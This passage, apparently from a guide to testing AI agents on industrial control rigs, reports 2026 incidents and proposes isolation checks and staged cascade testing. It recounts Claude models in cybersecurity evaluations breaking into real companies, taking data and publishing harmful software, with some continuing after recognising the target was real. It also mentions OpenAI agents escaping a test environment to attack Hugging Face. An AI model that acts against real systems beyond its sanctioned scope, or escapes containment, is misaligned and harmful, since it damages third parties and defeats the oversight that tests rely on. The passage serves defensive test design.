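The isolation around a simulator or rig can fail too. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the machines online.

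In four of the runs, the invented target company had the same name as a real website's domain. Claude couldn't reach the simulated target, found the real company instead, and obtained passwords and several hundred rows of data. In another run, a model uploaded harmful software to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. In the sixth, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the company was real.

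The earliest incidents dated from April, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed anything. These details come from Anthropic's own review, which Fortune (2026) also cites. Anthropic said it was discussing an independent review with METR.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. The open internet connection supports that view, since none of the models had to break out. But in the four runs against the same company, the model eventually recognised that the system was real, and that didn't make it stop. Plant operators therefore shouldn't count on an agent to notice that a test has reached live equipment and stop.

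Each mistake suggests a check for the tank.

| Mistake in the 2026 tests | Check at the tank |
|---|---|
| Both companies thought the machines were offline | From the agent's machine, try to reach the internet, the live historian and the live PLC, and start only if every attempt fails |
| An invented target had a real company's name | Give the test tank a tag and network address that no live equipment uses |
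| Anthropic and its partner misunderstood each other | Have one named person check and sign for the whole route, including the supplier's part |
| Nobody monitored the logs in real time | Have someone watch the connections and stop the test at the first unexpected one |
| The instructions set no limits on where to search | List the equipment the agent may use and forbid everything else |

The check on names and addresses matters especially in hardware-in-the-loop tests. Engineers often want to copy the plant's settings for realism, but an exact copy includes the live PLC's address. If somebody then plugs in the wrong cable, a command meant for the test PLC could reach the real one. For the same reason, test accounts should have different passwords from live accounts.

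The agent shouldn't be told that everything it can reach is simulated, because if that is wrong, it could mistake real equipment for part of the exercise. Its instructions can instead set the same limits that would apply in the live plant. This also makes the test more realistic, since the agent has less reason to behave differently.

If the model runs in a supplier's data centre, complete isolation may be impossible, but the plant can block every connection except the one to the model's address. Trying each route before the test would probably have revealed the open connection in Anthropic's case, but not the previously unknown software flaw that OpenAI's agents used to escape from their test environment before they attacked Hugging Face. Protecting against that kind of escape requires physical separation, with no cable or wireless link between the rig and the live controllers.

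### Can such limited tests reveal a rare cascade?

An engineer who favours testing in production could object that these precautions exclude the events that matter most. A serious cascade might happen only with a process at full speed, several agents, a tired operator and weeks of accumulated errors in shared notes, and a three-hour test with water has none of these.

The objection is largely right about any single test on the tank. Anthropic's six runs amount to about one in 23,500, so a random sample of 1,000 would have only a 4% chance of including one. But removing the precautions wouldn't solve this, because engineers would still need thousands of live runs to see a rare event, and each run would put people at risk. Four of Anthropic's six runs came from the same scenario, which suggests that choosing the right scenarios can matter more than adding runs.

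Engineers can study rare cascades more easily by testing one step at a time. Suppose a cascade has five steps, and each happens one time in ten once the previous step has happened. The whole chain occurs once in 100,000 attempts, so engineers would need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. But they can start a test in the middle, for example by putting the false sensor correction into the shared file and watching what the scheduling agent does. With 29 runs for each step, or 145 in total, they have a 95% chance of seeing any particular step happen at least once.

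Testing a cascade one failure at a time works even if the failures aren't independent, provided that each test starts from a complete copy of the state the previous failure would leave. This method can't find a cascade that nobody has thought of, but engineers can look for one by injecting random combinations of faults in a simulator, where failures do no physical damage. Bhole and colleagues similarly argue for failing early and often in a sandbox instead of in operation.

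Engineers can also prevent some outcomes without finding the cascades that lead to them. In the last phase of Idaho National Laboratory's method, the team tries to make the physical effect impossible by changing the equipment or the process. If the tank's only supply is a pump that can't lift liquid above 9.5 m, no exchange of messages between agents can make the tank overflow at 10 m.

That protection covers only the tank. If 20 tanks close their inlets at once, the harm occurs in the pipeline they share, which no single site's test rig includes. To test for it, the pipeline company would need a simulator that models all 20 sites and their agents, and every site would have to disclose how it had set up its agents.
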